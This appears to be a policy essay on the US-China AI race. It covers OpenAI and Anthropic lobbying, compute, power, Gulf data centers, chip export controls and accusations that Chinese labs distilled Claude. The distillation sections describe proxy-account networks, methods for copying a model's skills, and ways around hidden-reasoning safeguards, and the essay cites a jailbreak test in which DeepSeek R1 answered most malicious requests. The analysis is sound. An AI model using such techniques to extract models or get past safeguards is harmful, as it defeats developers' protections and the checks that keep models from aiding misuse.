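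The $175 billion is also less decisive than OpenAI suggested. It is about a quarter of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. At Stargate's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would buy 3.5 GW of data centers, roughly a third of what OpenAI has committed to build. In Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*, Lehane called the contest for this money "a zero-sum game" between American and Chinese projects, but the money's owners could also invest it at home or in something other than AI.

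OpenAI's best explanation of why it needs so many resources is a rule in the March submission that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor. If Chinese labs doubled their compute, American labs, with their 16-fold advantage, would also have to double theirs to keep the same lead, adding 16 chips for every one the Chinese labs added. The larger a lead based on spending is, the more it costs to match each Chinese advance.

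Lehane added a second rule, that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If he is right, by the time Chinese developers match an American model seven months later, that level of ability costs about a quarter of its original price. Many customers would be willing to wait. The falling price is a good reason to care about who supplies cheap AI to the world, but it gives little support to the idea that the first company to reach a new level wins the market.

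### Electricity, copyright and state laws

In its September 2025 infrastructure blueprint, OpenAI (2025) called the difference between Chinese and American power construction the "Electron Gap". China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024, equal to a third of the American grid, and had 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the United States had none. The October letter put American additions that year at 51 GW. Meeting OpenAI's target of 100 GW a year would nearly double that figure, but it would still be less than a quarter of what China added in 2024.

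It may not need to, since OpenAI's whole Stargate commitment is 10 GW, a tenth of one year's target, and Qian's point that electricity cannot replace chips still applies. American developers do have trouble connecting to the grid. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) puts the queue for the American grid at about 2,300 GW of projects, with new AI campuses waiting years for power. OpenAI's strongest requests are for quicker permits and for rules that let data centers connect early if they cut their use at peak times, because these address the delay directly and would cost the public little money.

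OpenAI's claim about copyright is much weaker. Lehane wrote in March that if Chinese developers could use all data freely and American companies lost the legal protection of fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, and authors and publishers were already contesting in court whether it covers AI training. Losing it would hurt American developers, but nothing in the submission shows that this would outweigh a sixteenfold advantage in compute. OpenAI also had a large commercial interest in keeping fair use protection, whatever China did.

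Lehane counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year and argued that the burden would help Chinese companies, because states can enforce their rules more easily against domestic firms. He proposed that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing should be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. In October he repeated the offer, naming CAISI, the government's model-testing center, as the partner. Congress would have to pass a law to override the states. A company could then avoid binding safety rules by joining a voluntary scheme, whereas by June 2026 Amodei wanted binding tests. In his letters, Lehane treats a narrowing lead as a reason to remove constraints and does not propose using any of the lead to slow development.

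### Four futures

OpenAI tested its own argument in a scenario exercise that it published around the turn of 2026. *The Prompt*, the index of OpenAI's policy newsletter, describes the exercise as four possible futures, some led by the United States and some by China. The exercise itself, Sam Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, looks two years ahead and builds a grid of futures from two drivers: how much compute each side has and whose AI the rest of the world adopts.

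| | American AI wins adoption | Chinese AI gains adoption |
|---|---|---|
| American compute grows fast | "America's AI Century": the United States solves its power and construction problems and opens a commanding lead | "China's AI+ World": China wins customers through price, customization and large-scale deployment |
| American construction slows | "The US Standard": Chinese models lag, and trust and alliances keep American companies in front | "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics": China leads in chips, models and adoption |

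In both futures on the left, American companies stay ahead, in one case despite a slowdown in building data centers at home. In "China's AI+ World", the United States has the compute but still loses ground. Adoption therefore affects the outcome of these scenarios more than compute does. This is in tension with OpenAI's request for 100 GW a year and fits better with its other theme, the spread of American AI abroad.

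Brannen also lists relief from export controls among the causes of the worst outcome for the United States, along with Chinese breakthroughs and an American slowdown. So OpenAI's own analysts accept that chip controls matter. They gave no probabilities for the possible futures. A blogger who reposted the text with a commentary from a Chinese viewpoint thought "China's AI+ World" the most likely, at 40%, because most of the value of AI, in the blogger's view, goes to those who deploy it well. The 40% is a guess, but Chan raised the same doubt about the power premise.

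### Spreading AI and withholding chips

OpenAI acted on the theme of adoption in May 2025 by launching OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help foreign governments build data centers and use its models. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that the Chinese developer Zhipu was courting governments in developing countries with a rival offer. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* repeats a phrase from Chinese media, "China's answer to OpenAI for Countries". The fear is that a country that builds its public services on Chinese systems will find it hard to leave them. OpenAI competes with Zhipu and so has an interest in giving this warning, though the popularity of Chinese open-weight models gives it some independent support.

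Anthropic and OpenAI differ in emphasis. In its May 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic blamed the small size of the American lead on evasion of export controls and the copying of American models, and argued that closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But Anthropic also wants democracies to win global distribution, and OpenAI's March submission called for keeping existing chip controls on China and for the government to consider extending them to chips used for large-scale training by trial and error and for serving models. The companies' priorities conflict over countries that are neither close American allies nor adversaries.

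Export rules must set how many chips such a country may have. Each shipment helps an American company become the local supplier, but it also adds to the chips outside the United States that smugglers can divert or Chinese developers can rent. A government that wants the United States to stay ahead will approve more sales if it cares more about the adoption of American AI than about denying chips to China.

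The AI diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, put countries in three tiers and capped the chips that the middle tier could buy. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* criticised the rule for splitting the European Union's internal market between tiers and for setting limits that sometimes defied market logic and could soon be obsolete. OpenAI's March submission kept the tiers but redrew them:

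- Tier I would include countries that commit to democratic principles in how they use AI and pose a low risk of diversion. They would face no national cap on compute. Their data centers would have to exclude Chinese equipment and meet common security standards.
- Tier II would contain only countries with a history of letting controlled chips reach China or its partners. They would face tighter controls, with a published route to promotion.
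- Tier III would cover China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It would receive no access to American AI systems.

These changes would remove most of the friction Rhodium described and give governments a reason to improve their customs enforcement. But a country falls into Tier II after it has failed to stop diversion, when the chips are already gone, and a seven-month lead leaves little time to learn from leaks. Caps are crude, but they limit the damage in advance. Without them, protection would depend almost entirely on the data center security checks that OpenAI also proposed.

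OpenAI also wanted American open-weight models to be readily available in these countries. Competing with Zhipu this way may take the fewest restricted chips, because a government that wants a model on its own machines needs only enough advanced chips to run it. But Chinese developers can use the same models, so spreading AI this way also undercuts some of the effort to deny it to China.

### The "backstop" dispute

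Who would pay for the American AI build-out became a public argument in early November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a government "backstop" could help attract investment, because nobody knows how long AI data centers will stay useful. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she said that federal loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing". With a guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders accept lower interest and taxpayers take on the risk. AFP put the cost of OpenAI's plans at more than $1 trillion. If OpenAI and its partners borrowed $1 trillion, each percentage point off the interest rate would save them $10 billion a year.

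Friar withdrew the idea within days, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promised there would be "no federal bailout for AI". ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* also quotes him counting at least five major American developers. This matters for the national argument because the United States could lose one company and keep its lead.

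Altman then wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) set his denial beside the October letter, sent ten days earlier, in which OpenAI requested loan guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers. Those requests do not strictly contradict him, but the earlier documents are harder to reconcile with his statement. The Blueprint had a proposal headed "Federal backstops", with purchase commitments and credit support for AI infrastructure, and in March Lehane had supported "government offtake and guarantees" to get such infrastructure built. OpenAI had already asked, in more careful language, for what Friar described, and its requests had drawn little attention.

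Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cited anonymous administration officials who said on 7 November that an AI backstop was not under consideration at the time.

The government did help in other ways. The October letter credits the administration with extending the tax credit for chip factories, speeding up security approval of AI tools for government use and pushing for standard rules on connecting large users to the grid. The White House also approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI, according to a New York Times headline of 22 May 2026 that Lehane cited four days later in his letter to Congress. He argued that the government needed more than a one-time payment, and compared strategic compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the emergency oil stock. He cited Los Alamos National Laboratory as evidence, because it already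 had a supercomputer and its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model on national security work as soon as the model became available.

The comparison with oil is imperfect, as Lehane partly acknowledged. Unlike stored oil, chips lose their value as better ones appear, which also worried Friar. The chips in a compute reserve would need regular replacement, and its users would need models to run on them. The reserve could serve national security and would also give companies like OpenAI a permanent customer.

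By late 2026, the assumption of government support had proved partly correct. Washington was willing to ease rules, buy AI for its own use and make deals abroad, but it had refused to insure OpenAI's debts, so the company looked for capital elsewhere, including from undemocratic governments. In November, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI had signed new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and sovereign investors, and that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

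### Who counts as democratic

Abu Dhabi is also the site of Stargate UAE, the first Stargate data center outside the United States. It grew out of a deal that Trump brokered in May 2025 for a campus of up to 5 GW. Washington had earlier restricted sales of advanced technology to the Emirates because of their close ties to China, as Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reports. The Emirati company G42 is building OpenAI's part, a 1 GW cluster, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* notes that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

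The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties. OpenAI's Blueprint defines democratic AI partly as AI that governments cannot use "to amass power and control their citizens". A data center whose builder answers to the head of national security fits poorly with that aim. OpenAI could reply that its term "democratic AI" describes the technology and the rules attached to it, and that a monarchy can build on American systems under American conditions. The March submission supports this reading, since it asks countries to deploy AI according to principles that the US government sets out. On this reading, the US government decides which countries qualify, and its decision can change with each administration or deal.

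The other defence is that the Emirates would otherwise turn to China. That argument is weaker for advanced chips, which China is short of, than for models, which China gives away. For the next few years the United States could probably have demanded more in return for its chips, including limits on surveillance like those in Amodei's coalition proposal of June 2026.

Amodei warned that a host government could seize a data center, so it matters who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* says that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, and projects that the site will reach one gigawatt in January 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. Whether the Abu Dhabi site adds to the democratic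 lead depends on who could use it in a crisis, when the building's owner would have an advantage that a contract may not remove.

The site has also been in physical danger. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target, The National reports. These threats came from Iran, while the restraint premise concerns China. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the government was quietly revising the 5 GW plan. According to The National, the new design spreads the campus over smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defenses and duplicate power and cooling. It costs more and can slow the training of large models, which works best when the chips are close together.

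An executive of a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano in October (*¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*) that construction "never stopped" and that the first 200 megawatts were almost ready. On 18 November, Epoch AI listed no capacity running at the site and expected those 200 megawatts in December, though its latest satellite image was a year old. Eighteen months after the deal, the site had not measurably added to American compute.

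Anthropic also sought Gulf money, in a different way, and faced the same difficulty. In July 2025 WIRED reported on a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, and conceded that this would probably enrich dictators. He wanted the investments to be purely financial and still opposed large training clusters in the region, because he thought control of AI's supply chain would give authoritarian governments military power. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

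Distinguishing between taking a government's investment and building data centers in its country is sensible, because a shareholder without a board seat cannot seize a data center. But the investment still gives the government some influence over a company that expects to need its money again. Amodei justified taking the money on the grounds that rivals had access to it and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. OpenAI could make the same argument for using Abu Dhabi's land and electricity. Neither company could finance its part of the democratic lead from democracies alone, or at least neither was willing to accept the disadvantages of trying.

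## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 and the copying of American models

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, released on 14 May 2026, tried to explain how democracies could turn a lead of months into one of years, which Amodei's essays had not done. It argued that democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects powerful AI to have arrived, if governments stopped Chinese developers from evading export controls and copying American models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that the paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

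### Four fronts and two futures

Anthropic warned that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, because it expected the contest to continue. It divided the contest into four fronts and described two futures, one in which the US government tightens its policies and one in which it does not.

| Front | What is at stake | If Washington acts | If Washington does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Who develops the most capable models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are only a few months behind |
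| Domestic adoption | Who makes the best use of AI in companies and government | AI brings the United States record economic growth | China spreads slightly weaker models through its economy and army more effectively |
| Global distribution | Whose chips and models the world economy runs on | Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centers win customers with cheap, adequate models |
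| Resilience | Who stays politically stable as AI changes the economy | No forecast | No forecast |

Anthropic ranked intelligence first because it expects the strongest models to shape military power and attract the most customers. It wrote that a government could deploy a new AI capability, such as finding software flaws or steering drone swarms, within weeks. It pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, which helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

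The neck-and-neck scenario is closer to the present than its name suggests, since Chinese models already trail by only about seven months. Anthropic introduced the paper with a warning that China might overtake America, but in the scenario Chinese models remain slightly weaker. The United States loses ground because China uses its models more widely at home and sells them more cheaply abroad. The bad outcome depends mostly on adoption, even though Anthropic considers model intelligence more important.

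Anthropic paired action by Washington with a large lead and inaction with a small one. It did not consider that China might catch up even if Washington acted, or that the lead might grow even if Washington did nothing. Its own evidence makes the second outcome quite possible, since it wrote that the compute gap appears to be widening and that Chinese labs lack the money to close it. It also left out a future in which those in the lead misuse it, although four months earlier Amodei had ranked powerful democracies as the second-greatest danger.

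Anthropic wanted policymakers to stop chip smuggling, the use of restricted chips in foreign data centers and the sale of chipmaking equipment through gaps in the rules. It also wanted Congress to make clear that unauthorized distillation is illegal, and officials to help American labs share information about it. It supported the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI, so that other countries would adopt it before cheaper Chinese systems took hold. None of these measures would require American developers to use any of the lead for safety, which Amodei had said in January would take legislation.

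### What the lead would do for safety

Anthropic argued that a large lead would make AI safer. In a close race, it wrote, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. As evidence, it noted that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published tests of whether their models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get past models' safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

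These figures are good evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but not that close competition weakens safeguards. To show that, Anthropic would have needed evidence that developers cut back their testing as a rival caught up. David Sacks's remark that a lead of six to nine months means "every month counts" is better evidence that officials think this way. Even if every Chinese lab fell two years behind, Anthropic would still compete with OpenAI and Google, so the pressure to release quickly might ease very little.

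Anthropic also claimed that the prospects for productive safety talks with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because the advantage gives Washington influence. It offered no example, and the history of nuclear arms control gives the claim little support. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The two countries first agreed to limit strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had largely caught up. AI could be different, because a country that is behind might want the leader's safety methods, but Anthropic did not say what Washington would offer in return for cooperation. Talks can also begin without a large lead. In the second half of 2026, IFP, which also wants to extend the lead, recommended that Washington use an AI dialogue it already had with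 Beijing.

### How one model learns from another

Developers call the stronger model in distillation the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". A poster for AI Village, a group at the DEF CON hacker conference, names five steps: select, seed, steer, generate and train. A developer copying another model's coding skill might go through them like this:

1. It selects a teacher and a skill, such as repairing software.
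2. It seeds the process with a varied set of programming tasks.
3. It steers the teacher by wording its requests so that the answers include what the student needs, such as step-by-step reasoning.
4. It generates thousands or millions of answers by sending the tasks to the teacher.
5. It trains the student on them, adjusting the student's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each word the teacher wrote.

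A company that owns the teacher model can also see the probability it gave to every other possible word, which gives the student model more to learn from. Outsiders usually get only the text. Copying saves compute, but Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry's safety body, says the result depends on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training.

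A developer can also use the model it is copying to grade its own model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so the developer needs a reliable source of scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek also got worked examples to train on by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

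Most distillation is legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator. Partly for this reason, Interconnects' *The distillation panic* called "distillation attacks" a "horrible term", although it agreed that American companies should stop Chinese labs from hacking their services. Helen Toner's Senate testimony (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat the copying as a breach of their terms of service, and so of contract. Export controls do not cover it, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. A contract is a weak defence against a foreign company that uses false names, so Anthropic has a practical reason to want a law.

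### The accusations

Anthropic has published three sets of figures, all from its own monitoring.

| Date in 2026 | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and politically safe answers |
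| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June | Software engineering and long tasks |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July | Software engineering and long tasks |

The February exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access from proxy services that create accounts under false identities and replace any that Anthropic closes. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said it identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic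 to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, the day before a Senate Banking Committee hearing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The larger of Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba came in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on seven Chinese labs. The counts overlap in time, so they cannot be added together. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day in the earlier period and 1.6 million in the later one, so either the copying sped up or Anthropic became better at spotting it. WDEZ, a radio station that carried the Reuters report, gave a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account per day, more than the average February account sent in total, so the number of banned accounts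 is a poor measure of the scale of the copying.

Anthropic alleged that some labs got data without sending bulk requests. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies, and that other labs bought saved conversations from resellers. If so, customers who thought they were talking to a Chinese chatbot were sending information, some of it sensitive, to an American company.

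DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba did not immediately respond in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In February Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had but did not publish the records, so outsiders have to rely on its attributions.

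Those attributions are plausible but difficult to make. The market in resold access also serves students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, as the legal and security site Lawfare notes, so a lot of the traffic from Chinese proxies has nothing to do with training a rival. But Anthropic is not the only source of the accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The Jamestown Foundation, a research group that studies China, found openly published Chinese papers on unauthorised distillation, some by researchers with ties to the military. Chinese labs probably did copy American models on a large scale, but the exact total for each lab is an estimate.

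Interconnected, a technology blog, argued that independent Chinese labs copy American models because they lack data, whereas large companies can get data from their own products and have much less need to copy. It dismissed the idea of a country-wide effort. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of by far the biggest copying campaign. If that accusation is right, a shortage of data does not explain all of the copying.

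### What the copying is worth

The number of exchanges does not measure how much Chinese labs gained from them. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the February total, yet CAISI estimated in April that its V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, close to the Chinese average. Either DeepSeek collected much more than Anthropic detected, or it did not need many exchanges to reach that level.

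IFP starts with the 13-month lead that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give, then subtracts the roughly 6.5 months that copying recovers. According to ChinaTalk, the figure for copying relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments in which DeepSeek trained much smaller models on the answers of its reasoning model R1.

As a formula, the expected lead is 3.25 × log₂(*R*) − *D*, where *R* is the American advantage in compute and *D* is the number of months that copying recovers. The 3.25 is 13 months divided by the four doublings in 16. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

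- The ratio of 16 is correct, even though Chinese labs rent and smuggle chips that are hard to count.
- Each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, now and in the past, for both sides.
- Talent, data and better methods do not give either side a large advantage of their own.
- DeepSeek's results from copying its own model also apply to copying Claude or ChatGPT.
- Copying and compute have separate effects, so one can simply be subtracted from the other.

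The ratio of American to Chinese compute matters most. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the compute of the United States as a whole at five times China's and expected China to be three to six months behind. Just Security's figures, 74% of high-end AI compute for the United States and 14% for China, give almost the same ratio. At IFP's rate, a fivefold advantage would explain the whole seven-month lag, which would mean that copying had closed almost none of the gap.

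| American advantage in compute | Lead expected from compute alone | Months left for copying to explain, if the actual lag is seven |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 |
| 11 times | 11.2 months | 4.2 |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6 |

The ratios differ partly because IFP compares the leading labs, while the lower figures compare whole countries, whose chips are spread over many companies and uses. IFP's comparison is better suited to explaining a gap between leading models, but it is harder to check because it depends on knowing what a few secretive companies have.

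DeepSeek's experiments are an imperfect guide too. The student models were far weaker than R1 and could learn from its full reasoning, while a lab copying Claude already has a fairly strong model and sees less of Claude's reasoning, so it might gain much less per answer. A teacher's value also changes over time. In February 2026, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* described Claude as especially useful for learning to carry out long tasks with tools, but predicted that this advantage would fade within months as other models acquired the skill. Compute and copying are also linked, because a lab with fewer chips can train on fewer copied answers, so tighter chip controls could slow Chinese labs more than the formula implies.

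ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese labs gain more than 6.5 months from following American labs. Besides copying the outputs of American models, they can wait for training data to become cheaper and use methods that American labs have already shown to work. Epoch AI doubts that this kind of learning can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need about three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving theirs.

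Anthropic did not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. At IFP's rate, even with no copying, a 12-month lead would take about 13 times China's compute, and a 24-month lead would take 170 times. Anthropic cited a study that expects an elevenfold advantage if the United States tightens its controls, which would produce a lead of about 11 months. To reach 24 months, Anthropic relies on feedback, in which labs with more compute make more discoveries and then use better models to develop the next ones. The evidence for this is mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks show faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Without such a speedup, Anthropic's measures seem able to achieve a lead of about a year at most, and only if they worked almost perfectly.

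### Defences against copying

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automated filters to flag attempts to extract it, and check reasoning that customers send back to them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

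These reductions are large, but if Anthropic's figure applied to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges would remain. The higher number is close to the total for all three labs accused in February, and the lower one is ten times DeepSeek's total. The percentages also come from the companies themselves and can't include copying they failed to notice.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and several already exist. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Coding ability is even harder to protect. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer has to be able to see each action, so a copier can record the sequences of actions, check which ones produce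 working code and train a model on those. According to ChinaTalk, coding is the skill that Chinese labs have copied most and the one in which they are closest to American labs. It is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

Closing accounts has limits as well. Lawfare reports that intermediaries forge identity documents and, when that fails, travel to poorer countries to recruit real people who will pass the checks in person. Stricter checks would catch more of them but would also inconvenience honest customers, whose heavy use can look much like that of someone copying a model. *The Distillation Game* found a similar limit in laboratory experiments, where student models that adapted to a defence recovered substantially more than standard tests suggested.

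The defences offer a way to test IFP's estimate. If copying shortens the Chinese lag by about six months and the new measures hold, the lag should grow towards a year as labs release models trained after the measures took effect. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, cited in late November 2026, was still six to seven months, but the model may have learned from data collected before the measures. If the lag stays there through 2027, either the defences have failed or copying never shortened it by six months. Anthropic has tended to treat a narrow gap as proof that labs are evading controls. That explanation needs a test of this kind because it could otherwise account for any result.

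### Cheap models and commercial interests

Nathan Leamer, who leads the group Build American AI, criticized Anthropic's paper in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*. He argued that most companies do not need the best model. He said a model with 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost would win far more customers, so China could become the world's default supplier without catching up in capability. Export controls might hasten this, in his view, by pushing China to build its own chips and other countries to buy them. Leamer also accused Anthropic of ranking intelligence as most important because that is where its expensive, closed models excel.

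His argument about cheap models is strong, and Anthropic partly accepts it. In its scenario where the two countries are neck and neck, China wins customers with cheap models, and Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could make up for weaker models. But it also argues that capable models attract customers, and that companies have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed American ones. Counting paying companies misses some use, however, because anyone can run an open-weight model without buying anything.

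Which view is right depends on the kind of power at issue. A lead at the frontier matters most where one side can use a new ability before the other has a defence, as in cyberattacks. A cheap, year-old model may be no use there. For influence over other countries' offices, schools and public services, price and the freedom to run a model locally probably matter more. Extending the lead to 24 months would do little to win over a government already satisfied with last year's Chinese model.

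Leamer described the paper's requests less fairly. He wrote that Anthropic's plan starts with strict safety regulation at home, implies limits on open models and neglects the spread of American AI. The paper contains no request for such regulation or for a general restriction on open models, and one of its three requests is for more American AI exports. Anthropic has lobbied for testing rules elsewhere, but they are not part of this plan.

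Anthropic still has a commercial interest in restricting distillation. Osmonbekov connected the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, since investors want to know whether rivals can cheaply reproduce what it sells. A law against unauthorised distillation would protect that business whether or not it did much for national security. It would also help Anthropic keep its prices high, a cost to American customers that the paper does not weigh.

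Anthropic's record on copying weakens its moral case. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusation alongside the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for allegedly copying more than 20,000 songs, and the company defends the training as fair use. The publishers allege copyright infringement, while Anthropic alleges fraud and breach of contract, but both accuse a developer of building a model from material whose owner objected. OpenAI had told the White House that losing fair use would end the race with China. American developers are thus asking Washington to protect their right to train on other people's work and to stop Chinese developers from training on theirs.

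## American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The American lead in AI comes mostly from computing power, though Chinese labs narrow it by copying American models. The US government decides which of the chips behind that lead China may buy, and it has changed its policy several times since 2022. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

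### What China cannot easily replace

The controls cover finished AI chips, the memory that supplies them with data and the machines that print them.

| Controlled item | What it does | Why China struggles to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Do the arithmetic that trains and runs models | The best American designs are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and Chinese factories make far fewer |
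| High-bandwidth memory | Sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy | Chinese companies cannot yet make it in large quantities |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers | Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has barred their sale to China since 2019 |
| Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines | Print coarser patterns, or fine ones in several passes | ASML makes most of them, and China has only begun testing its own version of the advanced type |

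The lack of EUV machines may be the most serious handicap, because it limits how many good chips China can make, whatever their design. SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's AI processors on DUV machines, which must print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and can introduce errors. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites industry insiders who think only about 40% of the chips on a wafer made this way work, against the usual 80%. SMIC would then need two wafers to produce as many working chips as a factory with EUV gets from one. If each chip is also a quarter as capable as an American chip of the same size, SMIC would need eight wafers to match the computing power of one wafer of American chips.

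China is working on its own EUV machines. According to Chan (2026), a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, though commercial use is probably years away.

### From the first rules to the H200

The first Trump administration stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from manufacturing for Huawei, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold EUV machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further and required licences to send advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to anyone in China. The rules covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling to China. The Commerce Department dropped the connection test in October 2023, which ended those sales, and added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in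 December 2024.

Officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, to stay below these limits.

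President Biden's last major step was the diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and took 18 months to issue a replacement. In April 2025 it had also imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip that worked as a ban, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

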